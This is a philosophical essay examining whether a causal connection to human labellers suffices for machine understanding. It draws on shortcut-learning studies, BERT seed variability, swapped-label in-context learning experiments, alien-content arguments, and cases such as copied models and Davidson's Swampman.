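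Technical choices can also affect how strongly a network relies on a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports experiments with Colored-MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose colours correlate with their labels. Networks relied less on the shortcut when they were trained in smaller batches, with fewer examples for each change to the weights. The annotators could have supplied the same labels whatever the batch size, and would have had no reason to know it.

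### One hundred copies of the same lesson

Training involves chance, so it can produce different results even with the same technical settings. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 instances of the language model BERT on the same labelled data. Each example had two sentences and a label for whether the second followed from the first.

On ordinary test examples, all 100 instances had an accuracy between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on harder examples, such as whether "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". It does not, although the sentences contain the same words. Accuracy on examples of this kind ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. The worst instance labelled the swapped sentence as implied every time.

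This comes closer than the random labels to testing what the link to labellers contributes. All 100 instances learned from the same examples, with the same labels from the same people, but they learned very different things about subjects and objects. If how well a system understands "follows from" depends on what it has learned, the instances understand it to different degrees despite having the same connection to the labellers. The labels may still refer to the same thing in all of them, as a defender of the causal view could reply, but that doesn't explain why only some of them could use the difference between subject and object.

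*The MultiBERTs* (2021), a later study, suggests that the differences begin before the models are trained on human labels. BERT learns first from ordinary text and then from labelled examples. On most ordinary test sets, pairs of models agreed on over 90% of examples whether or not they shared the first stage of training. On the sentence pairs that go against the usual pattern, agreement was 88% for models that shared the first stage and 82% for models whose first stage had started from different random weights. The gap is modest and again appears mainly on the cases that distinguish one rule from another.

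High accuracy on the harder examples also would not settle whether a model understands. It would show that the model was not relying on the crude rule that sentences with the same words follow from each other, but the model might still be using another shortcut. A perfect score on the 100 made-up applicants would not show that the credit classifier understood the words "high risk", since it would score just as well if the label were "blue".

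### Swapping the words in a prompt

A language model has already learned a good deal about the words people use as labels. People can also give it new labelled examples in a prompt, without changing its weights. If the examples swap the usual labels, we can see whether the model follows the examples or the words' ordinary use.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tried this with six tasks, such as deciding whether a review was positive. They put 16 examples of each class in the prompt, followed by a new case. In one experiment they swapped the two labels in the examples, so positive reviews were labelled "negative". They scored the answers by the usual labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would get 0%.

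When all the labels in its examples were swapped, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the examples. Small models hardly changed their answers. Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", whose usual meanings don't help with classifying reviews. Large models lost little accuracy, and small ones lost much more. On one task, Google's PaLM did no better than chance with 8 or 62 billion parameters, but did well with 540 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to set aside a label's usual meaning emerges in large models.

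That conclusion needed some qualification from the start, because further training on instructions made the PaLM models better at using "foo" and "bar" as labels but worse at following swapped labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that other models usually did significantly worse with swapped labels than with the original ones.

Small models have improved since then, though they still often fail to follow swapped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of film reviews correctly under the usual labels. When the examples swapped the labels, 47.4% of its answers followed the usual meaning and 52.6% followed the examples. Krishna Kumar also reports a "semantic override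 rate" of exactly zero, but that result is guaranteed by the definition. The rate counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, and no answer can match both.

### How a model uses "foo"

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how three models with three to four billion parameters process such prompts internally. In one of these prompts, a complaint about a restaurant might be labelled "bar" and an account of a pleasant evening labelled "foo".

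1. As the model processes each label, parts of the network called attention heads add information about the preceding sentence's class to the vector at the label's position. The vector for "bar" now carries both the label and the class *complaint*.
2. When the model reaches a new sentence, other attention heads compare its class with the classes stored at the labels.
3. They copy out the labels whose classes match. If the new sentence is a complaint, this makes "bar" more probable.

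To test this account, Gao and Gao replaced one sentence in the prompt but kept its label. They measured the change in the model's margin, which is the natural log of the right label's probability minus the natural log of the other label's probability. The margin fell by 2.87 when the new sentence came from the other class, but changed by only 0.08 when it came from the same class. So the label had become connected with the class of sentence, and the particular sentence hardly mattered.

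They also measured how much the model relied on the examples and how much on the ordinary meanings of the labels. For this they used labels such as "animal" and "food", and counted the label that fitted the examples as right. If *R* is the contribution of the examples and *P* the contribution of ordinary meaning, the two work together when the labels are normal and against each other when the labels are swapped:

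normal margin = *R* + *P*

swapped margin = *R* − *P*

*R* is therefore half the sum of the two margins, and *P* is half their difference. Gao and Gao compared four sizes of the Qwen3 model.

| Parameters | Normal margin | Swapped margin | *R* (examples) | *P* (ordinary meaning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
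| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

In the smallest model, the two contributions almost cancel out when the labels are swapped. In the largest, the label that fits the examples is nearly three times as probable as the other. Ordinary meaning also has more influence in the larger models, but the influence of the examples grows faster. Gao and Gao found the same kinds of parts at every size, so following swapped labels didn't seem to require a mechanism that only large models have. Their account covers short sentences, two classes and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Much larger models may work differently.

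Evidence from models that also process pictures supports the same conclusion. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models on pictures that either fitted or contradicted patterns a model would have learned in training. In one comparison, giving a 32-billion-parameter model 16 examples improved its accuracy by 15.1% on the contradictory pictures and reduced it by 1.6% on the others. Smaller models gained less.

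These experiments separate two histories that a word can have. *P* comes from how people used "animal" in the training text, and *R* from how one person has just used it in a prompt. Swapping the labels is a little like naming an aardvark Napoleon. A competent speaker can go along with the new use while remembering the old one. The models' answers reflect both histories, in proportions that depend on the models' size and training.

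The labels in a prompt also seem to rely on categories the model already has. Gao and Gao tried classes that they could not easily read off the model's vectors, such as whether a number was odd or even or what the third letter of a word was. More examples did not help the model connect these classes with labels. When Gao and Gao inserted the missing information directly, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. If this holds more widely, a person who labels examples in a prompt can show a model which of its categories to use but can't easily give it a new one.

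Using "foo" correctly for new complaints is a narrow achievement. A better test of whether a model has grasped a new word is whether it can use what it learned for a different task. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models' vectors could reflect relations among words set up by the prompt, but that the models often failed to use those relations to solve a further problem. The leading reasoning models, which generate long chains of text before answering, did much better than models with publicly available weights, but they didn't completely solve the task.

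### Categories without a name

The district rule and the hospital rule are easy to describe once someone has found them, but a model might also sort things in a way that matches none of our categories. Cappelen and Dever (2024) call this alien content in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, and argue that AI systems could have it.

They imagine a community where people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. A data-mining system searches medical records, weather reports, crime statistics, traffic data and more. It identifies a crucial factor carried by some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure, among others. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, but it might also be neither a disease nor a kind of violence nor anything else we have a word for.

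Cappelen and Dever add that when a system prints "Lucie is high risk", it might be using our words to express a content of its own. They describe their discussion as exploratory and claim only that this is possible. They also list credit-scoring systems among those whose developers *want* the outputs to have familiar contents. In the data-mining example, nobody had labelled the factor in advance. Training on labels should make a completely alien category less likely, because the category has to agree with the annotators' marks most of the time. But whether a borrower lived in the districts matched those marks 88% of the time, and many unnamed combinations of facts about borrowers might match them as often.

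Alien categories are too easy to find unless we set further conditions. We could invent the word "gloobish" for exactly the applicants whom the classifier rates "high risk". The classifier would then never be wrong about who is gloobish. This is the disjunction problem again, with one alternative for each applicant. Cappelen and Dever illustrate a related danger with someone who takes the position of a pet rock's quartz crystals to mean that the rock is saying it's snowing. They reply that not just any collection of properties can give something content. We could reasonably require an alien category to explain something beyond the outputs we used to define it. The factor in the data-mining example would meet this condition by explaining why people were dying younger, but being gloobish explains nothing about a borrower.

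Cappelen and Dever coined the word "gloobish" to ask how people could learn an alien category from a machine. People could define it as "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". Cappelen and Dever think this would be too easy, because someone who reads no Greek could likewise stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean, but would gain only "thin arms-length access" to that meaning. They would prefer "gloobish" to simply mean the property the system has found, with people's deference to the system determining which property that is. But they are not sure that people can defer to a machine in this way, since it may have no knowledge for them to respect.

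In this example, people are in the position machines are usually in. A doctor who learned from the system that a patient was gloobish could write the word in the patient's notes and pass it on to colleagues, but would still have to find out what the gloobish patients had in common with the birds.

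## Whether the causal criterion counts too many systems as understanding

A doctor who copies "gloobish" into a patient's notes has a causal link to the system that introduced the word, but may not know what it means. On the sufficiency claim, a machine could not be in the doctor's position with a label supplied by people, because its causal link to them would be enough to give it understanding. Søgaard objects that the causal criterion is permissive, because systems that seem to understand nothing can meet it.

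### When training fails

Søgaard lists several ways training can go wrong. If developers choose a bad step size or other setting, the weights may jump around without settling. In a network with many layers, the gradients for the early layers can almost vanish. If each of 20 layers halves the gradient on its way back, the first layer receives about a millionth of the correction. Training can also stop at weights that no small change would improve, even though a very different set would do far better. Some models collapse and produce the same few outputs whatever the input.

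A classifier can fail in these ways even when its link to the labellers is as strong as a working classifier's. Suppose two banks train classifiers on the same 10,000 files, labelled by the same people. One classifier learns to rate new applicants much as the labellers would, while the other collapses and rates everyone "high risk". The labellers meant the same thing by their labels in both cases, and the labels helped produce both sets of weights. If this causal link is enough for understanding, both classifiers understand "high risk", including the one that applies it to every applicant.

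Søgaard adds two language models that did learn something. One has memorised its training text and cannot go beyond it. The other has learned only that capital letters often follow full stops. The people who wrote the training text were using words in the normal way to write about doors, money and Peano. So the second model has the same causal link to those people as the best model anyone could train on the same text.

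### Benny and the door

In another of his examples, two language models train on the same text but start from different random weights. Both correctly complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but model A relies on "slams" and model B on "Benny". The training text contains no other sentence about slamming a door.

A made-up example shows how the difference could stay hidden. Suppose the only possible next words are "door" and "soup", and the score for "soup" is always 0. The score for "door" is 3 if the text contains the word the model relies on, and 0 otherwise.

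| Text so far | A's probability for "door" | B's probability for "door" |
|---|---|---|
| Benny slams the | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Maria slams the | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Benny eats the | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Both models have a loss of 0.05 on the training sentence, so nothing in the training favours A over B. Yet A seems to understand the sentence better. According to Søgaard, an externalist has no reason to say so, because both models have the same connection to the author. The hundred copies of BERT that learned different rules from the same labels are a real example.

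An externalist has a partial answer. That one sentence alone doesn't make "slams" a better clue than "Benny". "Slams" is the better clue because English speakers of every name slam doors, and people called Benny do many things that have nothing to do with doors. Those are facts about a community outside both models, so the standard that A meets may well be external. But A meets it, and B fails it, because of what each model learned, and a bare connection to the author doesn't account for that difference.

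### The step from reference to understanding

These examples count against anyone who thinks the connection is enough for understanding. Most externalists who write about machines argue only about reference, so reaching that conclusion from their work takes another premise:

1. A causal connection to the people who supplied a label is enough for the machine's label to refer to whatever theirs does.
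2. Sharing a word's reference is enough for understanding the word.
3. So a causal connection to the people who supplied a label is enough for understanding it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who denies that the collapsed classifier understands "high risk" must reject at least one premise. The examples do not show which one.

Søgaard never states premise 2, that shared reference guarantees understanding, and his broad use of "having semantics" makes the premise easy to miss. Butlin's condition about shared concepts does not imply it either, because that condition states only what a machine needs in order to understand, not what is sufficient.

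Many critics of causal chains reject premise 1. Kripke, Ostertag and *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* require an intention, Putnam requires links with perception and action, and Coelho Mollo and Millière require a function that comes from training. Baggio and Murphy hold that only people refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière also doubt premise 2. Titus would reject it, since a machine's word could have the same reference as ours even if its meaning explained nothing the machine does.

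The defenders of causal chains each accept something closer to premise 1, with different conditions, but none asserts premise 2. Lederman and Mahowald's photocopier case is almost a counterexample to premise 2, and Søgaard concedes in a footnote that the two are arguably agnostic about understanding. Butlin would also reject premise 2, because he asked for more than shared concepts.

So the permissiveness argument refutes a position that almost nobody in this debate has defended. It is still useful, because premise 2 is tempting. People rely on that premise when they reason that a chatbot must know what it is talking about because its words mean what ours do.

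### Could a defender keep the claim?

A defender of causal chains can give up premise 2 and say that understanding requires more than reference. The rubber stamp is then no longer a problem, because its words are about a kind of borrower even though the stamp understands nothing. This seems the right answer for anyone interested mainly in reference, and it doesn't affect the arguments about Peano and Luke. But it abandons the claim that a causal chain is sufficient for understanding.

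Someone who wants to keep that claim could say that understanding comes in degrees, and that the collapsed classifier has very little. Chen and colleagues describe what "deeper" understanding would be on different accounts. If understanding depends on internal models, a model containing Newton's laws of motion is deeper than one containing only Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. If it depends on abilities, deeper understanding means success over a wider range of cases. If it depends on history, deeper understanding can mean more links to the target, or more direct or accurate ones.

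Someone who thinks that history alone is enough for understanding can measure understanding only by history, and this gives the wrong answers. A classifier that collapsed after training on ten million marked files would understand "high risk" better than one that trained successfully on ten thousand. Chen and colleagues avoid this result because they treat history as an addition to a model or an ability. A defender might say that the link supplies a small amount of understanding and that learning adds the rest, but it is hard to see what that small amount would consist in. A person with a small understanding of "molybdenum" can at least tell us that it is a metal, while the collapsed classifier can do nothing with "high risk" that a stamp could not.

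A bolder defender of the causal criterion could accept that the collapsed classifier understands its labels. Theories sometimes correct ordinary judgements, as biology did when it stopped counting whales as fish, and perhaps our reluctance to credit a failed machine is a similar prejudice. But reclassifying whales was useful because they share lungs, milk and ancestry with other mammals, whereas the collapsed classifier shares little with the successful one besides its causal history. If we said that both "understand", we would need a new word for what only the successful one has, and we would then have the same dispute about that word.

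The result may look more acceptable if the system is larger. Chen and colleagues point out that the system can include people, as when it consists of a model and the person who prompts it. A bank with its loan officers, files and software may well understand "high risk". That does not mean each part of the bank understands it, any more than each part of a loan officer does.

The remaining option is to add a condition, such as requiring that the labels influenced the machine enough, since Søgaard notes that much of a model's training data has little effect on it. He objects that two models could then fall on opposite sides of the line because one weight out of a billion differed at the hundredth decimal place. That objection applies to any sharp threshold, and treating understanding as a matter of degree would avoid it. A more serious problem is that labels can have a large influence on a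 machine without helping it understand anything. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels reproduced every one of them, so the labels had greatly influenced its weights. The extra condition therefore has to concern what the labels led the machine to do, how it is organised, or what it intends.

### Six systems and five criteria

We can compare the possible conditions by applying them to six systems that produce the words "high risk". A printing press prints the bank's letters. A collapsed model outputs the phrase for every file. A memorizer stores each training file with the annotators' mark and guesses for all other applicants. Another network has learned marks that a programmer assigned at random. A shortcut learner gives the rating to anyone in the poorer districts. Finally, an accurate classifier rates new applicants well from their payment records but, like the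 small credit model, stores nothing else about lending.

The criteria come from the views already discussed. "Bare chain" is the sufficiency claim. "Intention" requires the system to intend to use the phrase as others do. "Function" requires it to have an internal state that training preserved because the state carried information about risk. The ability criterion requires it both to tell risky borrowers from safe ones and to draw inferences from the phrase. "Internal structure" requires relations among its states to match relations among the things concerned.

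| System | Bare chain | Intention | Function | Ability to discriminate and infer | Internal structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press | Disputed | No | No | No | No |
| Collapsed model | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Memorizer | Yes | No | Disputed | No | No |
| Trained on random labels | Disputed | No | No | No | No |
| Shortcut learner | Yes | No | Disputed | Discriminates poorly | No |
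| Accurate classifier | Yes | No | Probably | Discriminates only | Disputed |

The printing press is causally linked to whoever wrote the letter, but nobody trained it, so the sufficiency claim as stated excludes it. It is not clear that this exclusion is justified, since setting type also changes a machine because of what somebody wrote. If a system doesn't have to learn anything, it seems unimportant that one change was made by gradient descent and the other by hand.

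The random labels raise a different problem. The sufficiency claim requires people to have used the label in the normal way, and nobody judged these applicants. Søgaard describes the connection more loosely, as supervision from a programmer or an author, and a programmer did supply these marks. On the stricter reading, the memorizer would understand "high risk" and this network would not, which is odd because both reproduce a list and guess about everyone who is not on it.

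Whether the memorizer passes the function test depends on how narrowly we describe the function. Chen and colleagues' LOOK-UP program raised the same issue. Training kept each stored mark because it matched an annotator's judgment, so one could say that an applicant's entry has the function of recording her risk. But the phrase "high risk" also applies to indefinitely many people who are not on the memorizer's list.

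The shortcut learner raises the same dispute as the frog, over how to describe the function of an internal state. The network's state tracks addresses, and training preserved it because addresses correlated with the annotators' labels. The network fails the test if we describe the state's function as tracking addresses, but passes if we describe it as tracking risk, even though it has learned nothing about borrowers except where they live. So the function criterion may also be too permissive, unless a theory of functions can explain why the address description is correct. The accurate classifier is a better candidate for understanding, though the function of its state might be to track the annotators' opinions rather than risk.

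Internal accounts must also avoid counting too many systems as understanding. The level in a water clock tracks time. The governor on James Watt's steam engines had spinning weights that rose as the engine sped up, so their height tracked speed. Søgaard does not want to say that the clock understands time or that the governor understands speed, and his requirement that a world model have broad coverage rules out both. He admits that there is no principled cut-off. His requirement also excludes the accurate classifier. A more generous account might credit the classifier with some understanding of lending risk, but the renaming test suggests that it would still not understand the *phrase*.

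No system in the table passes every test, partly because all six are simple. A capable language model would do much better at inference and has a far broader internal structure. But a criterion can also be too strict, and the obvious way to check for that is to apply it to people.

### Elms, toddlers and faulty wiring

Putnam could infer from "that's an elm" that the thing was a tree and had leaves, but he could not tell an elm from a beech. The accurate classifier can sort borrowers but can infer nothing from "high risk". If understanding a word requires both abilities, neither Putnam nor the classifier understands its word, and if either ability is enough, both do. Most of us would presumably say that Putnam understands "elm" at least partly and that the classifier does not understand "high risk", which suggests that inference matters more than telling things apart. We may also judge them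 differently because Putnam could ask a gardener and correct himself.

A purely structural criterion also has a problem. Putnam's concepts of an elm and a beech were the same, so their structure can't determine which tree he partly understands. His connection with other speakers has to determine that. The causal chain therefore matters in the case of a competent adult, but only because he already has some grasp of trees.

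Children are a bigger problem for the intention criterion, which excludes all toddlers unless it includes the implicit intentions that Mandelkern and Linzen describe. Søgaard's requirement of broad coverage might exclude a child who knows thirty words if we counted only her words, but she can also see, reach for and expect many things she cannot name.

A causal chain alone is too weak a criterion, because it counts every child who repeats a word as understanding it. A baby who repeats "mortgage" after her father has a strong causal link to someone with a mortgage, but no parent would say that she understands the word. Our reluctance to say that the collapsed classifier understands its labels is therefore not just a prejudice against machines, because we apply the same standard to children.

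Sometimes it is right to deny that an older child understands, even when he has the facts. *Depth and deference* (2015), by the psychologists and philosophers Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, discusses an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which a man knows that faulty wiring burned down his house and tells his young son. The boy can give his teacher the correct reason, and Pritchard thinks he knows why the house burned down. But he has no conception of how faulty wiring could start a fire, so he does not understand why it did. The example concerns understanding an event rather than a word, but the boy still lacks understanding despite an unbroken causal link to the facts through someone who understands them.

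### How much weight can intuition bear?

The objection that the causal criterion is too permissive rests on intuitions about cases. Søgaard argues that the criterion "does not track our intuitions about understanding systems", but those intuitions may be unreliable. In the best-known appeal to them, John Searle imagines following a program that lets him return suitable Chinese replies to messages passed under the door, although he understands no Chinese (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Chinese Room Argument*). Philosophers have disagreed about the case for over forty years. People's reactions to it may also depend on picturing a man with a rulebook, which is not much like a trained network.

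In *Folk Attributions of Understanding*, Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo tested whether people's judgements of understanding depend on how someone came by their beliefs. In one story, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance forms a man who can correctly explain Mercury's orbit. Participants were only slightly less willing to say that he understood the orbit than to say the same of a man who had learned about it normally.

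Causal history mattered more in another of their stories. Rebecca has read a book about the Comanche, a Native American people, and can correctly answer any question about their dominance of the southern plains. In one version, the book's author had done careful research, and in the other he had hallucinated everything and happened to be right. Participants were less willing to say that Rebecca understood the history in the second version. A separate group had to choose whether she really understood or only thought she did, and they split about evenly.

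That is quite close to the situation of a language model, which also depends on whether the people who wrote its training text were in touch with the facts. It gives some support to the idea that a broken causal chain can reduce understanding. But Rebecca and the man from the swamp had all the right answers, so these stories cannot show whether a good causal history is enough for understanding. To test that, we need a case of someone with a good history who has learned little.

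One experiment in *Depth and deference* comes nearer. Richard has learned from others that general relativity explains some oddities in Mercury's orbit, but he cannot answer any follow-up question. Participants were more willing to say that he *knew* why the oddities occur than that he *understood* why. They treated his link to physics as enough for a fair amount of knowledge, but wanted more depth for understanding. Neither paper covers machines or the meanings of words, so they support Søgaard only indirectly.

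Judgements about machines themselves are easier to manipulate. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot, in which people read more understanding into a program than its workings justify. Cappelen and Dever argue that this impression soon fades with ELIZA but persists with language models. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might only strengthen the illusion.

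The way a machine is presented can also affect how people judge it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that people who watched short videos portraying language models as companions credited them with more mental capacities than people whose videos portrayed them as machines or tools. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) describes evidence from brain recordings that readers approach a text differently when they believe an AI wrote it. They expect good grammar and unreliable facts.

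However, what a text contains sometimes matters more than who supposedly wrote it. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports how people rated written advice from a person or an AI when it was labelled as coming from one or the other. For cognitive empathy, roughly how well the writer grasps someone's situation, the content of the advice made a bigger difference than the label. AI advice averaged 4.22 with a human label and 4.13 with an AI label, while human advice averaged 3.65 and 3.37. For emotional empathy, the label made the bigger difference. Human and AI advice scored almost the same under a given label, and the AI label lowered both by about a third of a point.

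This suggests that people judge a machine's grasp of something largely by what it produces, and are more reluctant to grant it feelings. *Folk attribution of awareness to artificial systems* describes people's attributions of awareness as "functionalist by default, essentialist by contrast". A functionalist here goes by behaviour, while an essentialist thinks that a machine can never fully have the mental states we attribute to humans. Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) also note that we know little about whether people think the mental states they attribute to robots are real, and ran a pilot study to measure this.

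These findings are a good reason to distrust the feeling that a fluent chatbot understands us. They cast much less doubt on the judgement that the collapsed classifier, which gives every applicant the same rating, understands nothing. The ELIZA effect leads people to see too much understanding, so it cannot explain why we see none here. Our judgement about the memorizer is also fairly reliable, because we can point to its failures with new files. The intuition that A understands better in the Benny pair is less reliable, because it depends on accepting that what happens inside a model matters. Anyone who saw only the completed sentence would judge the two models alike.

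We can defend that verdict without relying on intuition by asking what we use the word "understands" for. *Depth and deference* found that people's judgements about who understood something went together with their willingness to consult that person as an expert. A criterion that the collapsed classifier passes would be useless for deciding whom to consult, since we would learn nothing from consulting the classifier. The same reasoning separates A from B once the next sentence is about Maria.

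## Whether two identical models can differ in what they understand

The two models that finished the sentence about Benny had the same history but learned different things. Søgaard also describes the reverse, pairs of models that are identical inside but have different histories. Externalists expect such pairs to be possible, since Putnam's two Oscars were such a pair. Søgaard thinks the idea leads to absurd results when we apply it to language models, which anyone can copy.

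### A chatbot that training left unchanged

Suppose developers give a language model further training to turn it into a chatbot, but it already handles dialogue so well that none of its weights change. The original model and the chatbot are then identical. Butlin thought that chatbots could understand human language and that models built only to continue text could not, because the two have different functions. Søgaard concludes that Butlin must say the chatbot understands and the original does not. He makes the same objection to Coelho Mollo and Millière, but they claimed only that such a model has content, not that it has understanding.

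The sufficiency claim implies that both files understand, since both come from training on the same authors' words. Only someone who thinks that understanding *requires* a certain kind of history has to treat them differently. Butlin could also avoid treating them differently by giving up the contrast between chatbots and other models. Søgaard argues that ordinary language models pass Butlin's three tests for sharing our concepts if authors count as experts, and in that case both files pass.

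It also matters why the weights stayed the same. If the developers set the step size to zero by mistake, the training would have preserved any weights, so it gave none of them a function. But the training might have preserved these weights because any change would have made the raters like the replies less. Natural selection can work this way when it removes harmful mutations and leaves a species as it was. On a teleosemantic view, the chatbot's states could then gain a function from training that left the weights unchanged.

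### What a copy inherits

Søgaard next imagines that someone puts both files on a website, where people download them and share copies of their copies. If understanding depends on a file's history, some of these identical files understand language and others don't, because they were copied from different originals.

Copies seem to inherit the history of their originals, so we probably can't avoid this by denying that they do. A copied weight has its value because the original weight had it, just as a photocopied "Shakespeare" refers to the poet because of the page it came from. Millikan points out in *On Swampkinds* that biologists treat species in much the same way. They count an animal as a dog because other dogs produced it, so an animal that was merely like a dog would not be one.

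The result isn't absurd. Two identical stickers with the word "Gift" on them mean different things if one comes from a toy shop in London and the other from a chemist in Berlin, where the word means poison. Photocopies of the stickers also differ in meaning, even if someone drops them on the floor and we can no longer tell which is which.

If someone mixed up the files of two identical models, they could not find out which one understood its labels by asking the models questions. Both would make the same mistakes and respond to corrections in the same way, so knowing which one understood would not help anyone decide which to consult.

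Butlin's contrast faces a further problem if the website saves space by storing identical files only once. The same numbers on its disk are then both the original model and the chatbot. A defender could say that these numbers have both histories, including the one with human feedback, and so understand language. That would mean the original model began to understand language when somebody else uploaded an identical file.

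### Different values, same weights

In another of Søgaard's cases, two companies start with copies of the same model. One trains its copy to be non-sexist and the other trains its copy to be socialist, but the two trained models turn out to be identical. He asks whether the same output from the two models would mean different things.

An externalist can say that two identical models cannot differ in what they understand. Suppose both models output "Men and women should earn the same." The companies that trained them had different reasons for rewarding that sentence, but neither changed how English speakers use "earn". People can also assert the same sentence for different reasons and mean the same thing by it.

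Externalism does imply a difference if the people who supply the labels use a *word* differently. Suppose one bank calls borrowers high risk if their chance of default is above 5%, and another draws the line at 10%. Annotators at both banks label the same files, and no applicant in those files has a chance of default between 5% and 10%. The labels therefore match, and training from the same starting weights gives the banks identical classifiers. An applicant with a 7% chance of default then applies to both banks, and both classifiers output "high risk". If each output means what that bank's annotators meant by the term, the first bank's classifier is right and the second's is wrong.

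That isn't absurd, because the banks did mean different things by the phrase. But it would be absurd to add that one classifier understands the phrase and the other doesn't. At most, each would understand its own bank's phrase equally well. The same is true of the two Oscars and "water". Søgaard's chatbot case seems absurd because one file is supposed to understand language while an identical file understands none, and externalism about reference doesn't imply that.

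Someone who thinks a model's history matters to its understanding could reply that training counts only if it changes the model, so identical models never differ in what they understand. This reply led Søgaard to his pair of models, which differ only at the hundredth decimal place of one weight. Real models can't differ by so little. In a common 32-bit format, for example, the next number after 0.5 is about 0.50000006. Søgaard could use the last stored digit instead, but his own view faces the same difficulty. If we turned an untrained model into a trained one by changing one weight at a time, it would acquire a world model somewhere along the way.

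### Swampman

The philosopher Donald Davidson described a human version of the problem in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. This "Swampman" moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. But Davidson thought the replica could not recognise his friends, because it had never met them, and that it would have no thoughts and mean nothing by its words.

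Swampman differs from a copied model because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* emphasises, no machine copied him from Davidson. The equivalent would be a random-number generator happening to produce all the weights of a trained model. For a billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance of that is one in a number about 4.8 billion digits long. So a philosopher can deny that Swampman has thoughts and still hold that a copied file has whatever content its original had.

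Answers to Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo's story about Mercury's orbit suggest that many people find Davidson's verdict hard to accept. One reply is that historical theories deny Swampman less than people think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his brain has the same chemistry and the same narrow content as Davidson's. Teleological theories deny only that his inner states are true or false, accurate or inaccurate, in the usual sense.

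David Papineau and some other teleosemanticists reply that their theory describes how representation works in actual creatures, much as chemistry describes what water actually is, so an imaginary creature can't refute it. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* accepts that content depends on structures that *continue* to exist for a reason that gives them a function, and tries to reconcile this with the intuition that Swampman has thoughts.

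Millikan asks whether the dispute is only about words. When Davidson thinks of his wife, he has an evolutionary history, a history of dealing with her, a certain brain arrangement, and a tendency to think of her when she is present. These normally go together, so our ordinary use of "thinks of" may not settle whether the phrase applies to Swampman, who has the arrangement without the histories.

She argues that the question of reference, at least, is not just verbal, because only history could determine what Swampman's thoughts are about. Tending to have a thought when Davidson's wife is in front of him isn't enough to make the thought about her, since he might also have it when he sees her sister Elise in the garden. To count that as a mistake, we need to decide which situations are the normal ones for having the thought. For Davidson, we can look at the situations in which he learned to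 recognise his wife, but Swampman never learned anything.

This is the disjunction problem again, and Millikan's argument seems strong as long as the question is what Swampman's thoughts refer to. Her further conclusion, that he doesn't think at all, is harder to accept. She reasons that nothing selected his brain for thinking, so thinking is no more its function than making good soup for cannibals. But if lightning left a disk with the program from *Making AI Intelligible* that tests whether 5009 is prime, running it would still give the right answer. Swampman could likewise do long division and explain each step, so he seems to have some grasp of division, even if he perhaps has no thoughts about Davidson's wife in particular.

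If Swampman does understand, then a causal history is not necessary for every kind of understanding. But we can't learn from his case whether such a history is enough, because he doesn't have one.

### Random starting weights

Before training, a program fills a network with random numbers. Søgaard uses this practice in what he calls the Initialization Argument:

1. Training begins from random weights.
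2. Factors outside the model do not completely determine those weights.
3. The starting weights affect the finished model.
4. So factors outside the model do not completely determine the finished model.

He concludes that a purely externalist account of a language model is incomplete.

One could question premise 2, because computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed rule. For example, a rule might multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. If a programmer starts with 7, the next four numbers are always 6, 1, 8 and 11. The programmer's choice and the rule both come from outside the model, and Søgaard concedes in a footnote that his argument fails against a "die-hard externalist" who includes them in the model's causal history. But he doubts that they could explain much. Choosing 7 rather than 8 has nothing to do with how anyone uses the words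 "high risk", so premise 2 is true of the outside factors that externalists care about.

For premise 3, Søgaard compares training to being dropped somewhere in the Himalayas and climbing to the nearest peak, so where you end up depends on where you start. But a difference in weights isn't always relevant. Suppose a model multiplies its input by one weight and the result by another, and the labels are always four times the input. If both weights start at 1, training moves them both to 2. If both start at −1, they end at −2. The two models have different weights but give the same output for every input. Søgaard also mentions evidence that language models trained from different starts often learn similar structures. However, *The MultiBERTs* found that the start sometimes matters for sentence pairs that go against the usual pattern.

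Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion is only about the model's weights. Externalists about reference never claimed that history fixes every weight. *Making AI Intelligible* denies that reference depends on how a network processes a symbol. Two children who learn "dog" from the same parents will have different connections in their brains, but both will use the word to refer to dogs. For a conclusion about reference, Søgaard would have to add that whatever affects the weights also affects what the model's words refer to, and an externalist has no reason to accept that.

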